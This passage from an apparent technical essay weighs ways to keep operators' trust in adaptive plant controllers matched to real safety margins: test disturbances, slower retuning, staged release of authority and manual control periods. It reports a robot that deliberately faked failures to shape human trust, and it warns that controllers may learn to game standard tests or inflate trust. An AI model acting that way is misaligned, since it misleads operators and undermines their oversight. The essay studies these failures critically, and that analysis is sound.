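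In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot clearing a table with a person sometimes failed on purpose to pick up a bottle before it tried the wine glass, in order to match the person's trust to its abilities. People intervened less than they did with a robot that ignored trust. For the cooling plant, fewer interventions are a poor sign of success because overtrust also reduces them. A faked failure also misleads the operator about the controller, unlike a test that exposes a real weakness.

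*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) rules out such shortcuts by counting trust as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A designer can check this in a simulator by changing the margin while keeping the pressure record the same. If the operators' trust doesn't change, the design has not calibrated it, even if trust and margin agreed closely beforehand.

### Slower retuning

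A limit on the adaptation rate κ leaves the loop gain unchanged, so it delays a runaway without preventing it. The delay gives random warnings more time to reach the operator. If warnings come at a steady average rate, the fastest safe speed is:

speed = (noticed warnings per week × distance to the limit) / ln(1/p)

Here *p* is the acceptable chance of reaching the limit without a noticed warning. With 0.1 warnings a week, half of them noticed, a distance of 0.2 and a *p* of 5 per cent, the controller may use up 0.0033 of margin a week. Crossing that distance would take about 60 weeks, longer than most plants can wait for a controller to adjust.

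Engineers could limit only the changes that reduce margin and let the controller restore margin at full speed. But some faults require a quick increase in gain, as when the elevator lost part of its effectiveness in Habboush and Yildiz's simulation, and the limiter can't distinguish a needed increase from drift.

### Deliberate test disturbances

Engineers don't have to wait for a warning if they can make the plant produce one on demand. A small, sudden change in the pressure target shows how much the pressure rings afterwards, whether or not the controller's model is right. Adding delay in software reveals more. Suppose engineers delay the antenna's commands by an extra 0.1 seconds for a minute. At a gain of 3, the phase margin falls to 38°, and the antenna soon settles after a jump. At a gain of 5, it falls to 4°, and the antenna keeps swinging for a long time. At a gain of 7, the loop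 would become unstable, so the test must stop automatically when the swings pass a preset size.

Such tests add a negative term to the joint model, because thin margins now look bad to the operator before anything has gone wrong. They also supply the varied data that a quiet plant lacks. How often to run them depends on the retuning speed. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of revealing a thin margin and the engineers test every four weeks, a controller that takes 20 weeks to cross the last stretch is tested five times, and the chance that every test misses the thin margin is 0.03 per cent. A controller that crosses in five weeks is tested once, and the chance of a miss is 20 per cent.

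Linking the tests to retuning removes this difference. If the engineers test whenever new settings have used up another 0.05 of margin, the controller undergoes three tests before it reaches the limit at either speed, and the chance of passing them all is 0.8 per cent. A sticking valve uses up margin without any change in settings, so the plant still needs some tests on a fixed schedule.

A small test can miss limits that matter only in large movements, such as an actuator's top speed. Larger tests reveal more of these limits but disturb production and may cross a limit.

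### Releasing authority in stages

When operators have a test, they can raise a ceiling because of evidence about margin, not only because of a quiet month. The joint model's *M* then falls less steeply as trust grows. If test results determine half of the margin that growing trust would otherwise release, the loop gain at the midpoint halves, from 1.15 to 0.58.

A clean test is much stronger evidence than smooth running. Suppose an operator thinks a thin margin and a generous one are equally likely, and the test causes ringing in 90 per cent of plants with thin margins and 5 per cent of plants with generous ones. One clean test lowers the probability of a thin margin from 50 to under 10 per cent, whereas 20 quiet weeks in the earlier example lowered it only to 12 per cent. The test has to use the proposed ceiling, or a gain slightly above it, because a clean result at today's gain doesn't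 show what happens at a higher one. Lowering the pressure target during the test leaves some room for the pressure to swing if the plant rings.

Google's gradual widening of its cooling controller's boundaries resembles this scheme, but the public account doesn't describe stress tests at each step. The scheme's main weakness is probably that test results go out of date. An operator can learn little from a March test about a valve that began to stick in June, and people tend to leave a level of automation where they set it. A ceiling could therefore return to its previous value after, for example, three months unless a new test supports it. If the controller uses the test results in its own tuning, it may also learn to do well on the standard test without gaining margin elsewhere. Engineers should therefore vary the size and timing of the disturbances and keep some results out of the score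 used for tuning.

### Scheduled manual control

Regular periods of manual control keep the operator in practice and add variety to the data. In the earlier example, if the operator runs the plant by hand for a tenth of the time and valve positions spread by 5 points instead of 1 during those periods, the typical error in the estimate of the valve's effect falls from 16 to about 9 per cent. Scheduling the periods in advance also keeps them from clustering on days when the controller seems twitchy. The log should still mark them, so that the operator's rougher work doesn't count against the controller's settings.

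The same schedule does little to bring the loop gain below the threshold of 1. If self-confidence falls with disuse, as in the joint model's three-equation version, and the operator must run the plant by hand for a fraction *h* of the time, both reinforcing paths weaken by that fraction. The loop gain at the midpoint with the strong reward is then 1.54 × (1 − h). Manual operation for one shift in ten lowers it only to 1.39. Bringing it below 1 would take manual operation for more than a third of all running time, which would lose much of the benefit of automation.

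The schedule works better if practice alone maintains the operator's self-confidence, for instance through short exercises in handling difficult disturbances. If self-confidence stays constant, the gain returns to 1.15. The exercises should include recognising what the plant is doing as well as moving the valve, as the earlier data on airline pilots suggest. Practice on a plant close to its limits is risky, so the operator should restore some margin before taking over.

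### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes in the joint model | Effect on the loop gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin display | *c*(*m*) | Lowers it, possibly below 0 | Operators ignore it, or its limits are out of date |
| Transparency that responds to trust | *c*(*m*) at high trust | Lowers it only at high trust | Trust is hard to infer, and the system may learn to inflate it |
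| Slower retuning | κ | None | Slow response to real faults |
| Test disturbances | *c*(*m*) and the number of warnings | Lowers it, possibly below 0 | Small tests miss large-signal limits |
| Staged release | *M*(*r*) | Lowers it | Old test results |
| Scheduled manual control | Reliance and self-confidence | Lowers it slightly | Needs a lot of time |

Showing the operator the margin changes the threshold for a runaway. Slower retuning does not change the threshold, but it gives the operator more time to act. The two work well together because a display or test helps only if the operator acts on it before the controller reaches the limit. In the example with a self-confidence of 0.4, the loop gain is −1.54 when the operator follows the margin display entirely. If the margin appears only in a monthly report and both rates are 0.1 per day, the delay makes trust and margin swing more and more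 widely. Reporting the margin daily avoids this.

Whichever remedies a plant uses, it also needs fixed limits that no tuning may cross, because every one of them can fail.
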